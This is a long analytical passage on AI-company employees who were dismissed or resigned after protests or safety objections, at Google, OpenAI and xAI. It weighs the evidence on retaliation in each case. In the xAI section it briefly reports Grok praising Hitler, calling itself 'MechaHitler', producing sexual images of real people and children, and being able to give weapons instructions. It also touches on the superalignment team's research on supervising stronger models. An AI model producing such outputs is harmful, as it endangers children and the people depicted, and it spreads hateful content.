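US labour law protects employees, unionised or not, who act together over the terms and conditions of their work, such as pay, safety and harassment by colleagues. It usually does not protect protests over how a customer uses the product, however serious the consequences, because that use is not a condition of anyone's employment. Whistleblower statutes might protect someone who reports a crime to the authorities, but they do not cover a sit-in.

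The banners in Kurian's office addressed both working conditions ("end worker retaliation") and the product ("no AI for military"). The dismissed workers told the NLRB that their protest was "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work". They had asked Google to deal with the harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim employees, and with the distress they said Nimbus was causing staff.

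Protesters who refuse to leave may lose the protection of labour law, even if the subject of their protest is protected. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that workers who had seized a factory in a sit-down strike had lost that protection, even though their employer had broken labour law first. Employees who stay briefly and block nobody have a better case.

The NLRB has given remaining staff little help in judging the risk of protesting. The dismissed Google workers filed their charge on 29 April 2024, asking for their jobs back, lost pay and a promise that Google would not retaliate against lawful protest. The charge was still open in September 2025, according to HR Dive, and the press has reported no ruling since. The board had taken only about a year to bring its case over two of Google's 2019 dismissals, which it said were meant "to discourage employees" from acting together, CBS News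 reported. But this was an allegation by the board's lawyers, not a ruling, and *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* (Eidelson, 2021) reported that one worker's case ended in a settlement.

The dismissed workers have made more progress in the courts, where they rely on Title VII, the federal law that forbids employers to discriminate against workers or punish people for opposing discrimination. Google argued that the sit-ins were too disruptive to be protected. In September 2025 Judge Freeman refused to throw out the Title VII claims, because whether the workers had behaved reasonably depended on facts the court had yet to examine. Title VII protects only their objections to the treatment of colleagues, so it would not cover an employee who protested solely about Nimbus.

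### Disruption or opinion

One reason to believe Google is that it tolerated some of its critics for years. Skaf, one of the employees it dismissed on 17 April, had worked there since 2009. Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026) quotes a judge's summary of her allegations. According to that summary, she questioned Nimbus in May 2021, signed a petition against it that October and posted about it repeatedly, and in those years Google flagged her informally but never formally reprimanded her. She lost her job the day after she joined the New York sit-in, which she had helped to plan. Google had had three years in which to punish her for her opinion, which suggests that it dismissed her for the sit-in.

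Skaf's account also contains some of the best evidence on the other side. In December 2023 she reported an internal post that read "Israel will prevail", and Google's moderators left it up. When she then posted "Palestine will prevail", they removed it and temporarily banned her from the platform. They apparently had a neutral reason, since the first post predated a 12 October 2023 rule telling staff to avoid discussing the conflict. Even so, employees could see one slogan and not the other. In July 2026 the judge let part of her lawsuit go ahead.

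Google had also tolerated disruption when it had more sympathy for the cause. In November 2018 thousands of employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Pichai publicly supported them, and Google then ended forced arbitration of harassment claims. The walkout interrupted far more work than the sit-ins, though nobody occupied an executive's office or defied an order to leave.

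On balance, disruption is enough to explain why Google dismissed the nine people police arrested, and why Microsoft dismissed those who interrupted speeches or occupied Smith's office. It does not explain Microsoft's response to the vigil well, and whether it explains the dismissal of the other 40 or so at Google depends on evidence the company has not released. The companies restricted opinion more clearly through their rules on speech than through dismissals. Google's moderators deleted posts, and No Azure for Apartheid said that Microsoft had blocked internal emails that mentioned words such as Gaza. *Google worker says the company is 'silencing our voices'* (Kerr, 2024) reported the same complaint from Zelda Montes, one of the nine police arrested.

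### Resignations in 2026

The critics of military work who made the news in 2026 had resigned. A Google director left in June over the company's Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, resigned in October over its work for the US and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

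Liguori had written to her team in August 2025 to urge action on Nimbus. Google did not fire her for it, but a senior manager refused her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting. She told Breese that when she shared news articles about the contract on internal channels, Google deleted any post containing the word "genocide", under a policy against "aggressive language". She had been prepared for the company to fire her. She stopped working in April 2026, the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, and used up sick leave and holiday until she resigned.

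## OpenAI's dismissal of two researchers over alleged leaks, April 2024

In April 2024, five months after its directors tried and failed to remove its chief executive, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says OpenAI told him he would have received just a warning if he had not already been in trouble for sending directors a memo about security. The other, Pavel Izmailov, has not given a public account.

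### The November 2023 board crisis

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its directors owed their duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. According to Fortune (2023), Sutskever invited Altman to a video meeting at noon, where the directors told him he was being removed. In their public statement, they said little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

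More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He had his job back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, as did Sutskever, who had by then apologised and signed the letter.

The directors had told staff as little as companies usually do when they dismiss a critic, and most staff sided against them, although Sutskever did have a case against Altman. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and testified that the board had given him, like the staff, little justification.

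People still disagree about how much the crisis was about safety. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. The new directors replied that a review had found the old board had not acted out of concern about the pace of AI development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

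### Helen Toner's paper

Toner had clashed with Altman over public criticism a month before the crisis. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, an academic paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude. They wrote that Anthropic had avoided adding to the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to have set off.

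In an email to colleagues that the press later obtained, Altman said he had reprimanded Toner. He thought the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. He also wrote that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight, which was a reasonable concern because readers could mistake a director's opinion for inside knowledge. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

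According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had tried to push her off the board after the paper came out, and had lied to other directors to do it. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chairman, said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting the issues.

Toner had much more power than the researchers Google dismissed. Altman could not fire her or order her to withdraw the paper, and a month later she helped to fire him. She lost her seat because of that vote and the revolt that followed, so her case is poor evidence that the paper alone would have led to her removal. Still, employees could read in the press that a director had been reprimanded for a few paragraphs in an academic paper, and because they had no vote on the board, they could expect less patience.

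### The two dismissals

The Information first reported the dismissals in April 2024, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. It reported that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever and that it was unclear what either man had leaked. OpenAI had investigated internally before dismissing them, according to Silicon UK. Altman had rejoined the board the previous month.

Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which Sutskever and Jan Leike had led since OpenAI created it in July 2023. Its job was to find ways for people to control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the company's existing computing power and set a goal of succeeding within four years (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Izmailov worked on reasoning but had also spent time on safety. Both men helped write the team's first major paper, published in December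 2023, which tested how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a machine that outperforms them.

With little information available, other publications guessed. Gizmodo wrote that both men had leaked to journalists. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* raised the possibility that they were behind press reports about Q*, a secret reasoning project. Aschenbrenner later described a much less dramatic disclosure, to three researchers. There is no public evidence that either man was the source of the Q* reports.

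OpenAI has not said publicly what Izmailov allegedly disclosed or to whom, and the press has not reported any criticism he made of the company. He may not have been an internal critic.

### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner gave his side in June 2024 in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with his friend, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its algorithmic secrets or model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. He said he showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, most of whom told him it was helpful.

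After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy about this, apparently because the directors had pressed them on security. Human resources then gave him a formal warning. By his account, the HR officer told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party, and that the memo was unconstructive. He admitted to Patel that he had probably not been at his most diplomatic.

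In November 2023 Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign the letter supporting Altman, though he said he was pressured to. He thought the directors should probably resign because they had lost the staff's trust, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace them. He also questioned whether OpenAI should build critical infrastructure with authoritarian governments, and pressed its leaders to keep their public commitments.

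In spring 2024, a company lawyer called Leopold Aschenbrenner in for a talk that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, security and the government's role in AI. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI spoke to a couple of his colleagues and then dismissed him. He said the company had found the alleged leak by searching all his digital records from his time there.

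The leak was a document in which he brainstormed the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI uses that term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. In autumn 2023 he had sent the document to three outside researchers for comments. He said he first checked it for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides remained, but the recipients could not open it. He told Patel that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to one line about plans for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and "not setting timelines for preparedness".

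OpenAI also said he had been unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the document, which was more than six months old and had taken him a day to write. It objected to his conversations with outsiders, including someone at a think tank, about his view that governments would take over the development of AGI.

His most serious claim is that OpenAI told him, when it fired him, that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the security memo. When Patel pressed him, he said OpenAI meant the warning he had received for sharing the memo.

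### OpenAI's reply

While reporting *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Transformer asked OpenAI about the interview and received no response. A month later, in The New York Times' *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

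The New York Times revealed that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the police. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The newspaper reported that Aschenbrenner sent the board his memo after the breach. But according to CryptoSlate, OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined the company.

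If he meant that hack, the dates fit OpenAI's version better. He had been at OpenAI for less than a year when it fired him in April 2024, so he cannot have written a memo there weeks before a breach in early 2023. Either he was talking about another incident, which nobody has identified publicly, or he misremembered the order of events. A note on Patel's transcript says only that an item once linked there was not the incident he meant.

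| Aschenbrenner's claim | Other support |
|---|---|
| He sent directors a memo criticising security | The New York Times reported it, and OpenAI acknowledged his concerns |
| OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so | None; his word alone |
| A lawyer asked about his team's loyalty | None; his word alone |
| The alleged leak was a planning document sent to three researchers | None; The Information did not learn what the leak was |
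| He removed sensitive content first | None; his word alone |
| OpenAI's staff often shared such documents | Former colleagues agreed, but only by his account |
| The four-year planning horizon was public | Hetzner described the same goal |
| The earlier warning turned a second warning into a dismissal | None; OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his exit |

Several of these claims would be easy to check. A formal warning is normally put in writing, and he shared the planning document through Google Docs from his work account, so there would usually be a record of who had access. Neither side has published these records.

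### Whether the document was confidential

The planning date seems a weak basis for an accusation of leaking. When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it set a goal of solving the problem within four years, or by 2027. Aschenbrenner also said that Altman talked about such timelines in public all the time.

OpenAI could answer that a public research goal is different from an internal plan. An outsider who read the document might have learned that someone inside the company thought AGI could arrive in 2027 or 2028 and that OpenAI had set no deadlines for getting ready. If that is what the line meant, the lack of deadlines was more revealing and more embarrassing than the date. Aschenbrenner also decided for himself what was sensitive, and he did not claim that anyone had approved the edited version. The reference he removed shows that the original contained confidential material.

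In June 2024, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied to an open letter that asked for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. He wrote that the company's leaders had always let staff voice worries about AGI, with "just one red line", which was sharing confidential information. The blogger thezvi quoted him in *OpenAI #8* but doubted that this was the only red line. Achiam's rule does not settle the case, because a general planning date could be considered confidential or not. If Aschenbrenner is right that researchers sent safety ideas to outsiders "all the time", then either many of his colleagues also broke the rule or sharing such ideas did not break it.

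Some former colleagues thought he was careless with secrets. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reported that two people said they had overheard him tell the head of another AI company how many specialised chips OpenAI had. Both men denied it through representatives, and Goldman wrote that the alleged remark was unrelated to his dismissal.

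### The earlier warning as a reason for dismissal

Unlike a document sent outside the company, Aschenbrenner's memo to the board went only to people entitled to confidential information. OpenAI's board existed to check whether the company was following its mission. Patel suggested that OpenAI's best defence was that Aschenbrenner had gone over his managers' heads, but Aschenbrenner had gone to managers first. Punishing staff for telling the board about a security weakness also makes it harder for the board to supervise management.

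OpenAI's two possible reasons can both be true. Many employers increase the penalty for each offence, so a minor breach gets an employee with a clean record a warning but gets one who already has a warning dismissed. If OpenAI followed that practice, the document would have triggered the dismissal, and OpenAI could believe that his concerns about security "did not lead to" it. But he would have kept his job if he had never gone to the board, because he would not have had the earlier warning. Whether the dismissal was fair would then depend on whether he deserved that warning.

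Bourgeois's denial does not rule this out. She said his concerns had not led to his exit, but the press did not report her denying that OpenAI had warned him for going to the board or that the warning had counted against him.

Thezvi thought OpenAI had gone on a "fishing expedition" for a reason to get rid of Aschenbrenner. If Aschenbrenner reported the lawyer's questions accurately, they support that reading, because loyalty and the board crisis had little to do with a planning document. But OpenAI had a leak problem after the Q* reports, and an investigator looking for the source might well have asked who was angry with the company. Aschenbrenner also said he had been promoted a few months before his dismissal, with warm praise from Sutskever. That makes it less likely that the whole company had wanted him out since the memo, though Sutskever had lost much of his influence by 2024.

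The timing of the dismissal also looked suspicious to thezvi, because Aschenbrenner was just short of his "cliff", the point, usually after a year, when an employee's first shares vest. But OpenAI still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused. OpenAI therefore probably did not dismiss him to save money on his shares, although the offer gave it a way to buy his silence.

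Izmailov's case might have helped show how much the memo contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal, but outsiders don't know enough about it. If Izmailov lost his job over a similar document without ever having gone to the board, then a leak alone was enough, and the memo mattered less than Aschenbrenner believes. A much more serious disclosure by Izmailov would suggest that OpenAI normally dismissed people only for worse breaches than Aschenbrenner's.

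If Aschenbrenner described the document fairly, the most likely explanation for his firing is that he committed a small breach or none at all, and that OpenAI would have forgiven the same conduct in someone it trusted. He came close to accepting this himself when he told Patel that OpenAI had no obligation to keep him and could reasonably have said it no longer trusted him to follow the company line. Instead, OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking.

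### What safety staff could infer

Between April and June 2024, most employees knew only that OpenAI had accused two colleagues of leaking. Aschenbrenner said he and others pushed the company to explain what the leak was, so some staff learned more. The rest had reason to be careful with documents, but not yet to think that writing to a director was dangerous.

After the interview, employees who believed him could conclude that taking a concern to the board was risky, even after managers had called the concern helpful. The board had also become less promising because two of its most safety-minded members, Toner and McCauley, had left and Altman was a director again. Anyone who wrote to the whole board about a failing of management was therefore also writing to the chief executive.

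Safety research depends on criticism from people at universities and other labs, and a draft is most useful to them before the company has polished it. Aschenbrenner said he had removed what he thought was sensitive, but OpenAI disagreed months later. A careful colleague would therefore share nothing without written approval. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, also took care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials, according to the group's letter quoted by Chan.

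The search of his records was itself a warning to other staff. Few researchers could be sure that months of their messages and shared files contained nothing a lawyer might call confidential. They could reduce the risk by writing less down, but a team that studies dangerous technology needs a written record of its doubts.

Some colleagues could instead blame Aschenbrenner's manner for his dismissal. One current OpenAI researcher told Goldman that he had been willing to anger senior people "to a degree I found alarming", and a former colleague called him "a bit abrasive". Others admired the same trait. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, recalled that his proposal for marking ChatGPT's text as machine-written had stalled until Aschenbrenner offered to push it. An employee who thought tone was the problem might still write to a director, but more politely.

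### Departures from the superalignment team

Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May 2024, and Leike followed within hours. William Saunders, another safety researcher, had left earlier in the year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned in April after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

The two leaders explained their departures very differently. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he was leaving to work on something that mattered to him personally. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported. He also complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had recruited people to the team with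 a promise of 20% of the company's computing power, and had not kept that promise.

OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Less than ten days later it announced a new Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to make recommendations to the board, according to Morris (2024).

More people left over the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate in August that about 16 remained of some 30 employees who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI. Those who had left included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who had written the December paper with Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" while OpenAI concentrated on products. He also alleged a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and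 said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He had left the company four months earlier but still had friends there. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate crucial.

Thezvi thought it highly plausible that Aschenbrenner's dismissal had contributed to Sutskever's and Leike's decisions to leave. Neither man said so publicly. Leike's disagreement with management began before the dismissal, and Sutskever had hardly appeared in public since he voted to remove Altman. Kokotajlo had considered leaving before the board crisis. The dismissals may have confirmed some people's doubts, but there is no good evidence that they caused the departures.

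### The two men since 2024

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024, on the day Patel released the interview. He argued that AGI might arrive by 2027 and that the American labs were failing to protect its secrets from China, a concern he had raised in his memo. Many politicians and investors read the essay. Some AI safety researchers felt he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch, because he launched a hedge fund of the same name at the same time.

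Aschenbrenner's fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. In July 2026 it nearly collapsed when bets made with borrowed money went wrong, and it sold a large part of its shares to the investment firm Citadel. By August it had returned to the market with a $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026). BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reported that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. Its investors' money must therefore have grown more than fivefold in the first half. In November Aschenbrenner was considering a relaunch that would again use borrowed money, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).

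Izmailov's career is probably a better guide to what a typical colleague could expect. His profile on The Org lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic since May 2024. He had joined one of OpenAI's closest rivals within a few weeks of being publicly accused of leaking.

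## Devin Kim at xAI and Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI, 2025–2026

Devin Kim, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president at OpenAI, lost their jobs within four months of each other after pressing their companies for stronger chatbot safeguards. Neither company accused them of leaking or of disrupting the office, so colleagues could not read the dismissals as a warning against either. OpenAI denies that Beiermeister's objections had anything to do with her dismissal. Kim claims that his objections played a part in his, and xAI has not publicly responded.

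### Kim's warnings about Grok

Almost all the public evidence on Kim's case comes from Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed in a California court on 9 June 2026. It gives only his side, and Kim, unlike Chatterjee, did not make his claims under oath.

Kim joined xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in April 2024 after working at Amazon and at Scale AI, a supplier of training data. xAI had about 30 employees at the time, and he reported directly to Musk. He says he asked, before accepting the job, to talk about safety with a co-founder, Guodong Zhang, and with the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks. At xAI he built the software that thousands of workers came to use to collect training data. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead its research tools, under another co-founder, Jimmy Ba.

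Kim gives approximate dates for most of his warnings.

- December 2024: After xAI released an image generator for Grok, he complained to Hendrycks and Ba that safety work had too little money and support.
- January 2025: He warned that Grok could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons.
- June 2025: He and Hendrycks began to study Grok's political bias and its treatment of different racial groups. When the early results showed bias, he told Ba.
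- July 2025: He proposed stricter tests for biological risks, and training that would make Grok refuse dangerous questions. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim moved to the safety team full-time that month.
- August 2025: He sent xAI's legal department a written report on discrimination by the model. Ba received a copy.
- 12 September 2025: He briefed Musk on the project. He and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings to the company's leaders the following week.

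Kim describes Ba as the obstacle and Musk as something of an ally. He says Ba called AI safety "useless" and said "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim also says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required by European Union law, and that Musk had to intervene. According to Kim, Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly. On 12 September, Musk allegedly told Kim that Ba could not name a single scoring guide the company used to evaluate its models.

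This contrast helps Kim, because an employee trying to carry out the chief executive's wishes looks less like a troublemaker. Other parts of his account fit the contrast less well. He attributes the MechaHitler episode to clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias in Grok, at a time when Musk wanted the model to reject anything Musk considered "woke". Musk also did not answer when Kim wrote to him on the night of the dismissal to ask for his job back.

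### The dismissal on 15 September 2025

On the evening of Monday 15 September, Ba took Kim to an interview room. He said that the safety project was "not working out" and that Kim and the company should part. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who told Ba there was no basis for dismissing Kim. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired, then left. A human resources representative took Kim's laptop and walked him out. Hendrycks called later that night to say that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reason.

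Changing reasons are some of the best evidence of pretext, since a manager with a sound reason can usually repeat it. But Kim's lawyers do not say what the later reasons were. They write in their introduction that Ba made and withdrew "a series of false accusations" at the meeting, but their detailed account includes only the remark about the project. Hendrycks could supply the missing details as a witness, though he is not neutral. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president the week before the lawsuit, as Carrier Management reported.

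The reason Ba gave is unusual among these cases because it concerned the safety work itself. If the project was failing, xAI should have evidence of missed deadlines or faulty results. But if Ba meant that he disliked its findings, he came close to admitting what Kim alleges.

### The lawsuit and SpaceX's share sale

Kim lost his job almost nine months before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, planned to first sell shares to the public, and before it acquired xAI in February 2026. He filed his lawsuit on a Tuesday in June, and the share sale was planned for that Friday. People sometimes say that he lost his job days before the sale, which wrongly suggests that SpaceX wanted to be rid of a critic before investors looked closely. The date of the lawsuit gave Kim publicity, and perhaps bargaining power, but it has no bearing on why Ba dismissed him.

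Kim is suing both companies for wrongful termination, retaliation under California's whistleblower statutes, and related violations. He also claims that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting. Lawyers commonly allege more than one motive, but this one would explain the dismissal even if nobody at xAI minded his warnings. The complaint does not include the number of shares he lost or when they would have vested.

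Neither company nor Ba immediately responded to requests for comment, according to a Bloomberg report that The Star ran as *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety*. The press has not since reported a formal answer from xAI or a ruling.

Kim has asked for a jury trial, but he may not get one. SpaceX has tried to move other employees' lawsuits into private arbitration, where the public sees little of the evidence. The US District Court for the Central District of California granted one such request in its *Order Denying Motion to Remand; and Granting Motion to Compel Arbitration* (2024). It refused another in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), because the employee had alleged sexual harassment and federal law lets such claims stay in court. Kim alleges no harassment, so that exception would not help him if he signed an arbitration agreement.

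Kim's lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient". They point to the months after his dismissal, when Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent, and of children. Those images only loosely match his warnings, which were mostly about weapons and racial bias. The December 2024 complaint followed the release of an image generator, but it was about resources. The MechaHitler episode matches his warnings more closely, because he had begun to report bias only weeks before.

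### Beiermeister and the "adult mode"

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy and had worked at Meta and Palantir, according to LatestLY. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults. Two months earlier he had said on a podcast that he was proud OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar". He defended the erotica plan as a way to let people use AI as they wished, "without being paternalistic", Fortune (2025) reported.

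Beiermeister opposed the feature, which became known as "adult mode", and raised concerns about OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation. The company dismissed her in early January 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal on 10 February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) noted that OpenAI also praised her and said her dismissal was unrelated to the issues she had raised.

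OpenAI's praise for Ryan Beiermeister, whom it had just dismissed for discrimination, is poor evidence that the company doubted the charge, because a polite statement lowers the risk of a defamation suit.

Beiermeister's colleagues could not easily test the charge against what they knew of company practice. When OpenAI objected to Aschenbrenner's planning document, other researchers could at least compare it with documents they had shared themselves. The press has not reported what Beiermeister allegedly did to her colleague, or whether anyone independent investigated it. OpenAI had a proper reason to keep such details private, since the man who complained also had a right to fair treatment. US law forbids sex discrimination against men as well as women, and ignoring his complaint because the accused was a safety advocate would have wronged him. As in the earlier cases, the company's silence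 about the details is weak evidence either way.

### The end of the adult mode

OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In late March it shelved the plan indefinitely. According to Android Authority, the company said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date as of 6 September.

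The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that some employees could not see how the feature served OpenAI's mission. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and one warned that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach".

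OpenAI also could not reliably keep children out. Its age-estimation software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them.

Sexual images of children that Grok had produced alarmed OpenAI's investors, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). The scandal that Kim's lawyers cite in his favour therefore also helped to end the feature Beiermeister had opposed.

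OpenAI's retreat from the feature suggests that Beiermeister's doubts about it were reasonable. It does not show that the discrimination charge against her was false, because someone can be right about a product and still discriminate against a colleague.

### What closeness in time can show

The order of events matters because an objection cannot have caused a dismissal that managers had already decided on. How strongly a short gap between an objection and a dismissal suggests that one caused the other depends largely on how often the employee objected.

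Suppose a retaliating employer always acts within a month of an objection, while dismissals for other reasons happen at random times. An employee objects once in two years. If she is dismissed for an unrelated reason, there is a 1 in 24 chance that it happens in the month after her objection. A dismissal in that month therefore multiplies the odds that it was retaliation by 24. For a colleague who objects every two months, the chance is 1 in 2, so a dismissal within a month of an objection only doubles the odds. Timing is the weakest evidence of retaliation when the critic is persistent, although persistent critics may be the ones who annoy their managers most.

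Kim says he gave warnings in six of the ten months from December 2024 to September 2025, so almost any dismissal that summer would have come soon after one. He had also been complaining to Ba for nine months without losing his job. It is more telling that Ba dismissed him on the next working day after Kim briefed Musk, and in the week of the planned demonstration.

That timing fits at least three explanations. Ba may have wanted to keep Kim's findings from the other leaders. He may have resented a subordinate who reported to Musk while Musk was questioning Ba's competence, a more personal motive than a dislike of safety work. Or he may have lost faith in the project and decided to end it before the demonstration. Musk already knew about the findings, which weakens the first explanation a little, although a demonstration to all the leaders would have been harder to ignore.

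The timing of Beiermeister's dismissal is less informative, because press reports do not date her objections. People inside and outside OpenAI argued about the adult mode from October 2025 to March 2026, so a dismissal at any time in that period would have looked suspicious.

Courts are also somewhat cautious about inferring retaliation from timing. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that an employer's decision to go ahead with a step it was already considering is not evidence of retaliation. California is more generous to employees, and one of the statutes Kim relies on presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, unless the employer rebuts this. Kim's report to the legal department and his briefing of Musk both fall within the 90 days. xAI would therefore probably need evidence that it had another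 reason, provided the court agrees that the law protected what he reported.

### Evidence that would decide each case

| Evidence | Kim | Beiermeister |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and conduct records | Reviews from 2025, and any sign before September that the project was in trouble | Earlier complaints about how she treated colleagues |
| Comparable staff | Whether Ba dismissed or reassigned people whose other projects failed | How OpenAI punished other executives over similar complaints |
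| Who decided | Whether Ba acted alone, and whether Musk approved | Whether those who judged the complaint had also argued with her over the adult mode |
| When they decided | Messages from before the 12 September briefing | The date of the colleague's complaint, compared with the dates of her objections |

Kim's promotion counts against any claim that he was generally poor at his job, but it came nine months before his dismissal and was for building software tools, not for safety research. Kim also says that most of the safety team left xAI after he did, but doesn't say whether they resigned or Ba dismissed them. If Ba dismissed them too, he may have been hostile to safety work in general, or cutting a team he considered unproductive. Ba left xAI in February 2026, so he has less reason to protect the company as a witness, though he still has his own reputation to defend.

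Other OpenAI employees questioned the adult mode, and the press has not reported that the company dismissed any of them for it. This is some evidence for the company's account. But as vice president of product policy, Beiermeister could obstruct a launch in ways that a doubtful engineer could not, so OpenAI might have tolerated the others and still wanted her gone. It would help most to know when the male colleague complained. OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker if he complained before she opposed the adult mode and the company acted only afterwards, and much stronger if an outside investigator upheld a complaint that had nothing to do with the product dispute.

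On the present evidence, Kim has the stronger claim of retaliation. He names a witness, describes a manager openly hostile to safety work, and says the reason given for his dismissal was thin and soon changed. xAI has not yet replied, and its response could change this assessment. There is too little evidence about Beiermeister's dismissal to be confident either way.

### What colleagues saw

Kim's colleagues at first had even less information than Beiermeister's. xAI employees could see in September 2025 that he had gone, and those close to Hendrycks may have heard more, but the detailed allegations did not become public until June 2026. By then, many of the people best placed to learn from the dismissal had left xAI, including most of the safety team and every founder except Musk.

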